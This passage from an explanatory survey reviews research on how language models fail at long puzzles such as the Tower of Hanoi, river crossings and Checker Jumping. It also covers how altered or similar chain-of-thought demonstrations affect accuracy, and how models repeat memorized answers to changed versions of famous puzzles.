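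On the smallest puzzles, the models without long chains of thought did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed completely on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

The reasoning models' chains grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but became shorter near the size where accuracy fell to zero, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. OpenAI's o3-mini showed this most clearly. In Claude's chains for easy puzzles, the correct solution often appeared early, and the model then explored wrong ones. The correct solution appeared later on harder puzzles and never appeared on the hardest.

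Puzzles with longer solutions weren't always harder. Claude almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but it failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 trips, making its first mistake around the fourth trip. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large river crossings in training because examples are rare on the web.

Shojaee and colleagues also added the recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt as pseudocode. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one. But accuracy hardly changed, and the models still failed at about the same number of disks. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble with both finding a procedure and carrying one out.

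### Objections and replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures mainly to the design of the tests. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper.

Lawsen's main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi requires very long answers. In another person's replication, a model had stopped partway through a solution "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens per move, a complete list of moves for 12 disks fits within the 64,000-token limit, but a list for 13 doesn't. The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. In a revised comment, Lawsen accepts that the failures come well before the limit and argues instead that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

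Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. If a model had merely stopped early, the moves it listed would all have been correct.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each prompt started from the arrangement the model had reached, so no single answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules. The researchers made only ten attempts at each size, but their results are good evidence that answer length wasn't the main problem.

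Lawsen's objection to the river crossings was stronger. Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which are impossible to solve, and had counted every answer to them as a failure. They removed these puzzles from the later version but pointed out that the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, which is solvable.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river crossings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held two, where at most three pairs can cross, so the earlier failures at three pairs don't apply to reasoning models in general. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle takes 197 trips but no search, because two pairs can repeatedly cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, with every actor always beside the right agent. A boat for three can't hold two pairs,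 so the solver has to split pairs up, and Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat that size.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk tower instead of listing the moves. In a small number of trials, the models nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they knew the method, or at least had seen programs for it, but not that they could carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues compared asking for a program to letting students use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand.

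If the models already knew the recursive method, supplying it in the prompt would have added little. Shojaee and colleagues addressed this by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is probably less familiar, and again found no real improvement. But their pseudocode for Checker Jumping describes a search that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. It doesn't specify which move to make, so a model following it would still have to find the solution. The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, so that experiment is the better test of whether a model can follow a procedure.

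### How errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *T* moves without a mistake with probability

$$P = p^{T}.$$

Because each extra disk roughly doubles *T*, the chance of success can fall steeply even if the model never gets worse at choosing a move:

| Disks | Moves | Success if *p* = 0.999 | Success if *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
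| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically 0% |

Independent errors don't fully explain Claude's results, however. A first mistake around move 100 suggests that *p* is about 0.99, but Claude did much better on five disks than the 73% this predicts. If errors were independent, the first mistake should also come at about the same point in any long solution. Yet Claude sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve.

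To test whether random sampling caused R1's mistakes in Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues had the model always choose its most probable token. It still failed, and its accuracy at eight disks was slightly below the 18.2% it had reached with sampling. This rules out sampling as the main cause, but errors could still accumulate because the most probable token can also be wrong.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a formula in which the errors aren't independent. They assume that a model's attention to earlier tokens is always slightly off. Because the same weights process every token, these small errors tend to add up rather than cancel out, and the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. The predicted accuracy for a task of length *c* is

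$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)} \int_0^{\,q/(2rc^2)} t^{\,q/2-1} e^{-t}\, dt$$

where *r* measures the noise and *q* is roughly the number of ways in which a token can plausibly go wrong. Γ is the gamma function, which here scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

To test the formula, they asked models for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk solution and gave them a rule for finding each move directly. The model writes the number of the move in binary, and the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right, gives the disk. Move 6 is 110 in binary, and its rightmost 1 is in the second position, so disk 2 moves, as in the three-disk solution above. Each disk always goes round the pegs in the same direction. The researchers also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution wouldn't work.

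Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, and the formula fitted the results well. The best fit for Gemini 2.5 Pro was *r* = 0.000075 and *q* = 3.0, which puts accuracy at 50% at about 130 moves, compared with about 69 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and 37 for R1. The next table compares the formula for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a model that assumes independent errors and also gives 50% accuracy at 130 moves.

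| Moves | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 59% |
| 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 20% | 34% |
| 400 | 3% | 12% |

In the formula, accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops quickly, much as it did in Apple's experiments. A sudden drop therefore doesn't require a sudden loss of reasoning ability.

The formula's good fit is weaker evidence for the proposed cause because the formula has two adjustable numbers, and a version with uncorrelated errors fitted the data about equally well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, though it worked when the prompt made the model follow a fixed procedure.

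One of Raju and Netrapalli's prompts does support the idea that attention is the problem. The prompt had Gemini 2.5 Flash label every digit with its place in the number before multiplying, which should make the right digit easier to find. With this prompt, Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary one. Hattie Zhou and colleagues had similar success with prompts that kept listing the digits still to be added.

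### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (November 2025) reported that GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special reasoning training, solved the 20-disk tower completely. They called the model separately for each of the 1,048,575 moves. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new arrangement, which a program put into the next prompt.

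The system sampled several answers for each move and accepted one once it was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were in the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

If the model gets each move right with probability *p*, and an answer needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance of completing *s* moves is at least about

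$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

With *p* = 0.999 and a lead of three, this gives a 99.9% chance of solving the 20-disk tower. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. A less accurate model with *p* = 0.99 would succeed only about 34% of the time with a lead of three, but about 99% with a lead of four.

Voting on each move corrects a mistake before later moves depend on it, whereas voting on complete solutions would rarely produce a majority, as with Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld plans.

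The formula assumes that errors in repeated answers to the same step are independent. This was nearly true in a trial on 10,000 steps, where two runs of the model never made a mistake on the same step. In the full solution, though, a few steps were unusually hard, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also split the puzzle into short pieces, but a stronger model failed at eight disks. Besides voting, the main difference is that Meyerson and colleagues supplied a strategy in every prompt. Without one, a model that starts from the middle of a solution must work out which disk to move next and where. A written procedure may therefore help a lot when the prompt also gives the current arrangement, even though it didn't help Apple's models write the whole solution at once. Neither group tested the strategy separately from the voting, so the strategy's contribution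 is uncertain.

### Steps that voting can't correct

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this holds for the Tower of Hanoi but not always for Checker Jumping. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step. In Checker Jumping it got most steps right nearly every time, but with 12 or more checkers of each color it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. On those steps, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

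The prompts contained a strategy that determines a correct move in every position, unlike the search that Shojaee and colleagues had supplied. Most mistakes occurred when the model wrote out the new board after choosing a move. In a long row of identical letters, o4-mini tended to leave out a checker and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers to prevent this, but didn't test it.

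Instead, they gave the model a chance to recover by looking ahead. Their method first asks for the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves at a time from both the current position and the previous one. Each sequence counts as a vote on the disputed move, and the program discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted.

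| Model | Checkers of each color | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

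With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers of each color but solved it 96% of the time with 16. Its success depended on whether the solution included a step that was hard for the model, not simply on the number of moves. The hard steps differed between models, so they aren't intrinsically difficult.

Lookahead helps because a model can get a step wrong when it starts with that step but right when the step comes later in a sequence. On its hardest step with 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 was right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. However, with 13 checkers of each color, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with lookahead, compared with 1.5 million with voting.

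### Execution, planning or the test

The Tower of Hanoi results are mainly evidence about how well models carry out a solution. Models could write a program for the puzzle but couldn't reliably list the moves, and their accuracy fell on long solutions even when Raju and Netrapalli gave them a rule for every move. But GPT-4.1 mini could carry out a million moves when it made only one move per call and a program counted votes on each move, so a model that fails to write a long solution in one answer may still be able to follow the method.

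River crossing requires more planning than Tower of Hanoi, and the models Shojaee and colleagues tested failed at solvable puzzles with only three pairs. Their failures at six or more pairs were due entirely to the test, because those puzzles had no solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show a narrower difficulty with boats that force the solver to split up pairs.

Newer models' accuracy still drops suddenly as puzzles get harder. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). They used nine kinds of puzzle, among them the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and river crossing. Accuracy was high on easy puzzles but often fell by more than half beyond a certain difficulty, and longer chains of thought didn't reliably help. Utsho and colleagues take these drops as a sign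 that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, because they expect a model that follows an algorithm to get worse gradually. That inference fails for the Tower of Hanoi, where a model that follows the algorithm with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks but 2% of the time with twelve.

The shorter chains near the point of failure are harder to explain as accumulated errors. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave shorter answers on towers it couldn't solve, even though they had asked for only a few moves at a time. They think the model stops early on puzzles it rates as too hard, while Lawsen thinks models shorten their answers to save space. In either case, the model might have been able to continue correctly, so part of the failure may come from how much it attempts rather than what it can do. None of these experiments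 included the strongest models of late 2026, which may carry out much longer solutions in a single answer.

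## Altered, unhelpful and unnecessary demonstrations

Demonstrations can help as little as the algorithm in Apple's Tower of Hanoi prompts did. When they raise a model's score, the score doesn't show which part helped. Researchers have looked for the useful parts by damaging demonstrations in controlled ways and by comparing prompts with and without them.

### One demonstration in several forms

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, altered demonstrations for GSM8K math problems. One demonstration asks how many chocolates remain if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The table shows shortened versions of this demonstration and text-davinci-002's accuracy on 800 problems when every demonstration in the prompt had the same kind of fault.

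| Form | What follows the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Answer: 39. | 15.4% |
| Wrong answer | Answer: 51. | not tested |
| Correct steps | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. Eating 35 leaves 74 − 35 = 39. Answer: 39. | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | Her sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more. They ate 35, and 10 + 35 = 45. That leaves 45 − 6 = 39. Answer: 39. | 39.5% |
| Scrambled steps | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32. Leah began with 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister with 35. Together they had 42. Answer: 39. | 23.1% |
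| Irrelevant steps | Patricia wants to donate 19 inches of hair and keep 31, so she needs 19 + 31 = 50. She has 29, so 50 − 29 = 21 more must grow. Answer: 21. | 11.0% |

In the invalid version, the 6 doesn't follow from anything, yet these demonstrations worked far better than bare answers. They scored 39.5%, compared with 48.5% for valid demonstrations and 15.4% for bare answers. The researchers describe this as keeping over 80% of the performance. Measured from the score for bare answers, the invalid demonstrations kept about 73% of the improvement.

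The model rarely imitated the bad logic in invalid demonstrations, and when it answered correctly after them, its own steps were nearly always valid. It did imitate other faults. After irrelevant demonstrations, 15 of the 20 chains the researchers read had nothing to do with the question, and many were about stock subjects such as cats and dogs. After demonstrations with their sentences out of order, 14 of 20 chains were also out of order.

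Wang, Min and colleagues conclude that the model could already reason about such problems, and that the demonstrations mainly showed it what an answer should look like. GPT-4 Turbo's success on coin flips after incorrect demonstrations fits this conclusion, but Hattie Zhou and colleagues' addition experiment doesn't, because code-davinci-002 followed the mistakes in its prompt. The results may differ because the addition prompts spelled out a complete procedure, whereas the invalid steps about Leah follow no rule that would apply to another problem.

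### Random labels and Greek letters

Other researchers had already tested demonstrations with wrong answers on classification, where a model sorts texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. For example, a demonstration might label "a dull film" as "positive". In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six models, the largest of them GPT-3, prompts with 16 randomly labelled demonstrations. This usually lowered scores on classification and multiple-choice questions by 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels.

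Random labels are right half the time when there are only two categories, so this test is fairly mild. The researchers also tried labels that were always wrong. In three of four combinations of model and task, the demonstrations kept at least 92% of their benefit. In the fourth, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Other changes to the demonstrations lowered accuracy more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text in the usual way. Demonstrations with only texts or only labels worked about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. The models thus benefited from seeing typical inputs, the possible labels and the layout, even when the texts were paired with wrong labels.

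Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, divided chain-of-thought demonstrations into three components: symbols, patterns, and text. For example, if Shawn has five toys and gets two from each parent, and the steps end with 5 + 4 = 9, the numbers are symbols, the equation is a pattern, and the remaining words are text. They changed one component at a time in experiments mostly on PaLM 62B.

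Replacing the numbers in the demonstrations with Greek letters lowered accuracy on GSM8K only from 27.4% to 25.7%, while direct answering scored 10.1%. Incorrect equations also did little harm, but completely removing either the patterns or the text eliminated the benefit. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh think the two work together, with the text helping the model bring in everyday knowledge, such as that two toys from each of two parents make four, and the pattern guiding the form of the output.

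Their claim that the particular symbols hardly matter is too broad. On date problems, replacing every date with the word "DATE" lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 37.4%, erasing more than half of the gain over direct answering (31.6%). On a task about sorting single digits, using two-digit numbers in the demonstrations raised accuracy from 60.6% to 80.0%. As Wang, Min and colleagues point out, many of the altered demonstrations were also still correct, because the questions had changed along with the steps.

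Most of these results fit the view that a demonstration prompts a model to use a format and a skill it already has. In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, for instance, a model can still identify the task from the other features of a demonstration whose label is wrong. But if this were the whole explanation, demonstrations could never teach a model an unfamiliar rule.

### Larger models follow changed labels

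In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the prompt to test whether models learn from the demonstrations or rely on what they already know. If every positive review is labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive", a model that relies on what it knows will keep answering correctly, while one that learns from the prompt will answer wrongly.

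When all the labels were reversed, small models mostly kept their original answers, but text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31%. GPT-3, the largest model that Min and colleagues had tested, dropped only to about the level of guessing, which partly explains why labels had seemed unimportant. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that reversing the labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse.

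In a second test, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", so that a model could learn what the labels meant only from the demonstrations. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. The largest models could also classify lists of numbers by an arbitrary linear rule, which is better evidence of learning because the "foo" and "bar" test only renames a familiar distinction.

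Training affects how much a model relies on the prompt rather than on prior knowledge. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed labels. Even when every label was reversed, the tuned model's accuracy against the correct labels never fell below guessing. A model can therefore be good at learning a new notation from demonstrations but bad at following one that contradicts its prior knowledge.

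### When the examples only fix the format

By 2025, many models could solve standard math problems without examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models including the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 72 billion weights) on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. They asked for step-by-step reasoning in every prompt, so they were comparing zero-shot with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

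Demonstrations first appeared to help on GSM8K because of a scoring fault. The instructions asked for the final answer in a marked box, but widely used evaluation software took the last number in the response, so a correct answer in the box could be marked wrong. Demonstrations led models to end with a sentence that the software could read. When the number in the box was scored instead, zero-shot prompting did better than the standard demonstrations.

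They then tried several ways of choosing eight demonstrations. The stronger models mostly did the same as they did without demonstrations, or worse. The few gains from other numbers of demonstrations were around 0.2 points. Solutions written by DeepSeek R1 or the large Qwen2.5-Max made better demonstrations than the usual ones, but prompting with them only occasionally beat zero-shot prompting.

Demonstrations helped weaker models, including LLaMA2-7B, the first Qwen-7B and the recent but tiny LLaMA3.2-1B. Qwen2.5-1.5B, though much smaller than the two older models, did best without any. Newer training had apparently made the examples unnecessary, probably because it included many worked solutions.

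In most tests, replacing half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" also made little difference. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations, but one of their results suggests that demonstrations changed what LLaMA3.1-8B wrote without improving its accuracy. The model made almost the same number of mistakes on GSM8K with and without eight demonstrations, but only about half of them were on the same problems.

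In *EffiReason-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested damaged demonstrations on commonsense and logic as well as mathematics. They deleted, repeated and reordered steps, and slightly changed some numbers. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, Qwen2.5-7B lost little accuracy in any of the three areas. Its accuracy fell more with methods that ask for extremely short steps, perhaps because these depend more on copying the style of the examples.

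### Similar examples can mislead reasoning models

DeepSeek advises users to give R1 a problem without examples. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's guidance for its o-series models also recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts. One possible reason is that people wrote the usual demonstrations for weaker models, so a reasoning model that imitates those demonstrations may reason less thoroughly.

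To test this, the researchers gave five open reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, long solutions by R1 as demonstrations. For each test question, they picked the most similar solutions from a collection of 114,000. One demonstration lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one demonstration lowered accuracy by 1% to 5% and three by 4% to 8%. Some of the models had been trained on R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the harm.

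The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a model treats a similar question as the same question and copies steps from the demonstration. In their example, the demonstration splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test question asks about eight-digit numbers that use these digits and are divisible by 22. The model's solution required the digits in odd positions and those in even positions to each add up to 18.

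Wang, Liang and colleagues count this as a mistake, but the conclusion is correct. A number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums differ by a multiple of 11. Because the eight digits add to 36, the difference must be even. A difference of 22 would require four different digits that add to 7, but the smallest possible total is 10. The sums must therefore be equal. At most, the model left out this argument or the requirement that the last digit also be even.

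Their other explanation is that models fail to extract a useful strategy and adapt it. In this example, the demonstration forbids certain adjacent pairs and lists them all. The test question is about choosing chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides. The model should have listed every group of three neighboring chairs, but it ruled out any two adjacent chairs. This mistake could also come from copying the demonstration's rule about pairs, so the two explanations overlap.

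The proposed remedy, called Insight-to-Solve, removes the demonstration before the model solves the problem:

1. The model compares the two questions and notes what is similar and what is different.
2. It reads the demonstration's solution and writes down which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the new question using those notes, without seeing the demonstration.

A longer version then has the model suggest, review and revise its reasoning. The researchers compared both versions with self-consistency on the AIME, using three votes for the short version and 32 for the long one to keep the number of calls similar.

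| Model | No demonstrations | Short version | Vote among 3 | Long version | Vote among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% |

Both versions beat a single attempt without demonstrations, but a vote among 32 answers, also without demonstrations, did slightly better than the long version. Much of the improvement may therefore come from extra computation, although on GPQA the long version beat the vote for two of the three models. The remedy does seem to avoid the harm that demonstrations otherwise cause.

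### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

A correct example can also mislead a model if it is unlike the question. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, changed film reviews so that "I can say this film is wonderful" became "I can't say this film is wonderful", and updated the label to "negative". When all 32 demonstrations were changed this way, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%. Replacing reviews with irrelevant facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, did much less harm. The researchers think the models learned to reverse the sentiment and did so on ordinary reviews too. The largest models from 2026 were almost unaffected.

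Their logic experiment is closer to a puzzle. The model has to draw a conclusion from a list of premises, and the altered demonstrations contain extra facts and list the premises in a different order, while the reasoning and answer stay the same. These are the results at the hardest level:

| Model | No demonstrations | 8 ordinary demonstrations | 8 altered demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
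| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3% | 75.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.5% | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Even the altered demonstrations were better than none for four of these six models. Qwen2.5-72B gained nearly 16 points from ordinary demonstrations, although Cheng and colleagues found no clear benefit for the same model family on mathematics. The demonstrations included reasoning steps, so part of the gain may come from models writing their own steps. Among the 2026 models, the effect ranged from a small loss to a gain of about 9 points.

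Most of the evidence against demonstrations comes from mathematics, which developers train models on heavily, and from small or openly available models. It doesn't establish how demonstrations affect the strongest models of late 2026, or how they affect performance on puzzles with unusual rules.

### When a demonstration is still useful

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on 500 calendar problems involving clock changes, time zones, repeated hours and the international date line. When clocks go forward in spring, for example, one minute after 1:59 a.m. can be 3:00 a.m. Each answer had to match one of five exact forms, including a pair of times for ambiguous clock readings. The fairest baseline for the few-shot prompt is one that explained the rules and format but gave no examples. The few-shot prompt added demonstrations with answers but no steps.

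| Model | Instructions only | 2 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.2% | 41.0% | 51.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8% | 33.8% | 35.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 28.8% | 36.8% | 42.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2% | 36.8% | 41.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 45.0% | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 63.0% | 71.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 73.0% | 76.6% | 67.8% |

Part of Qwen's gain came from giving more answers in a valid form, with the share rising from 64.2% to 96.2% with two demonstrations. But Gemma's accuracy rose by 11 points with eight demonstrations, even though all its answers were already in a valid form with instructions alone. The demonstrations may have shown Gemma how to apply the rules, or which of the five forms each kind of problem required.

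The drop for GPT-5-nano and Gemini with eight demonstrations is probably misleading, because their results cover only 412 of the 500 problems and the missing answers count as wrong. Among the problems with a result, GPT-5-nano's accuracy was about 80% with two demonstrations and 82% with eight, although the missing problems may have been harder.

A demonstration is most likely to help when a puzzle has unfamiliar rules, notation or answer formats. ARC puzzles are the extreme case, because the examples are the only source of the rule. The translation methods for logic grids also used examples to show the model a formal notation. In a coin puzzle, a user might want "H2" to mean heads up after two flips. A demonstration with three people and two flips would show that the number counts flips rather than people.

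For a familiar puzzle, it is reasonable to start by stating the rules and the required format without examples, especially with a reasoning model. If examples seem necessary, they should show any steps the model needs to write. Examples without steps can make performance worse than giving no examples, as they did for GPT-4 on Ishay and colleagues' logic puzzles.

Prompting advice that works for one model may fail for another. In *RCCM*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested instructions rather than demonstrations. They found that asking for very short steps raised Phi-4 Mini Reasoning's correct answers from 83 to 98 out of 120 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 88 to 56. A user who has several puzzles with known answers can compare prompts with and without demonstrations on the model they plan to use.

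## Familiar puzzles with changed details

Researchers also change the question itself, which is especially revealing when it is a famous puzzle. In one, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. If he leaves them alone together, the wolf will eat the goat, or the goat will eat the cabbage. Now suppose he has locked each in its own crate, so he can safely leave any of them together.

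| Crossing | Famous puzzle | With crates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the goat over | Takes the goat over |
| 2 | Returns alone | Returns alone |
| 3 | Takes the wolf over | Takes the wolf over |
| 4 | Brings the goat back | Returns alone |
| 5 | Takes the cabbage over | Takes the cabbage over |
| 6 | Returns alone | |
| 7 | Takes the goat over | |

A model that still answers "seven" may have recalled the famous solution. It may instead have overlooked the crates or taken them for a mistake in the question. Or it may have understood the question but been unable to work out the shorter plan. To test whether the model can work out the plan, an experimenter can put the same logic into an unfamiliar story, such as carrying three parcels upstairs one at a time. To test whether the model took the crates for a mistake, the experimenter can state in the prompt that the wording is deliberate.

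### Phantom recall

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles by hand, changing a constraint, a number or another detail so that the old answer no longer applied. They call it "phantom recall" when a model confidently repeats a memorized solution that doesn't fit the new puzzle.

The researchers describe the leading models' accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 did best with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o got 29.5%. The researchers write that people do much better but give no score for them.

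One of the original puzzles has an ant at each corner of a triangle. Each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The ants avoid a head-on collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One answer explicitly treated the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". This misreading is understandable because the variant's wording is odd.

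A puzzle about choosing the safest of three rooms gives clearer evidence of recall. In the well-known version, one room holds lions that haven't eaten in three years and must be dead. The variant changes three years to three days, but the models still answered that the lions would be dead or harmless.

The researchers classified the steps in 50 reasoning chains from five open models to find where they went wrong. About half the steps were sound, and between a quarter and a third reached a wrong conclusion. The most common problem with premises was too little evidence for the conclusion, followed by assumptions that the puzzle didn't support. Models also often failed to eliminate all the wrong options. No category covers recalling a stored solution, so these figures don't support the researchers' claim that phantom recall was a dominant cause.

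They then tried a stricter prompt that told the model to read the puzzle twice, check its answer, and not to use memorized solutions or unstated assumptions.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% |

Every model improved, but four of the five still got most of the variants wrong.

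### Separating the explanations

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 famous puzzles trivially easy with small edits. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. They can never all become the same color, because each meeting changes the difference between the counts of any two colors by 0 or 3, and none of the starting differences is a multiple of 3. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

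For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also put the easy version into a new story. For example, the chameleons became fans of three football clubs.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this test scored 5 to 19 points higher with the new story, so they could solve some of the puzzles they failed in the familiar wording. But even o3 failed a fifth of the new stories, so familiarity doesn't explain every failure.

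The researchers also read the models' solutions to all 97 easy puzzles. They found material wrongly carried over from the original puzzles in 76 of GPT-4o's solutions and 38 of o1's, sometimes even when the answer was right. For the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but its only reason was that the usual proof of impossibility no longer worked. It never mentioned pairing off the two equal groups.

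In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models treat a changed detail as a typing mistake. They wrote 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese. In one pair, the original question is when two cars 300 km apart will meet if they drive toward each other. In the changed version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Average accuracy was 52 percentage points lower on the changed problems, and o1's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 29.9%.

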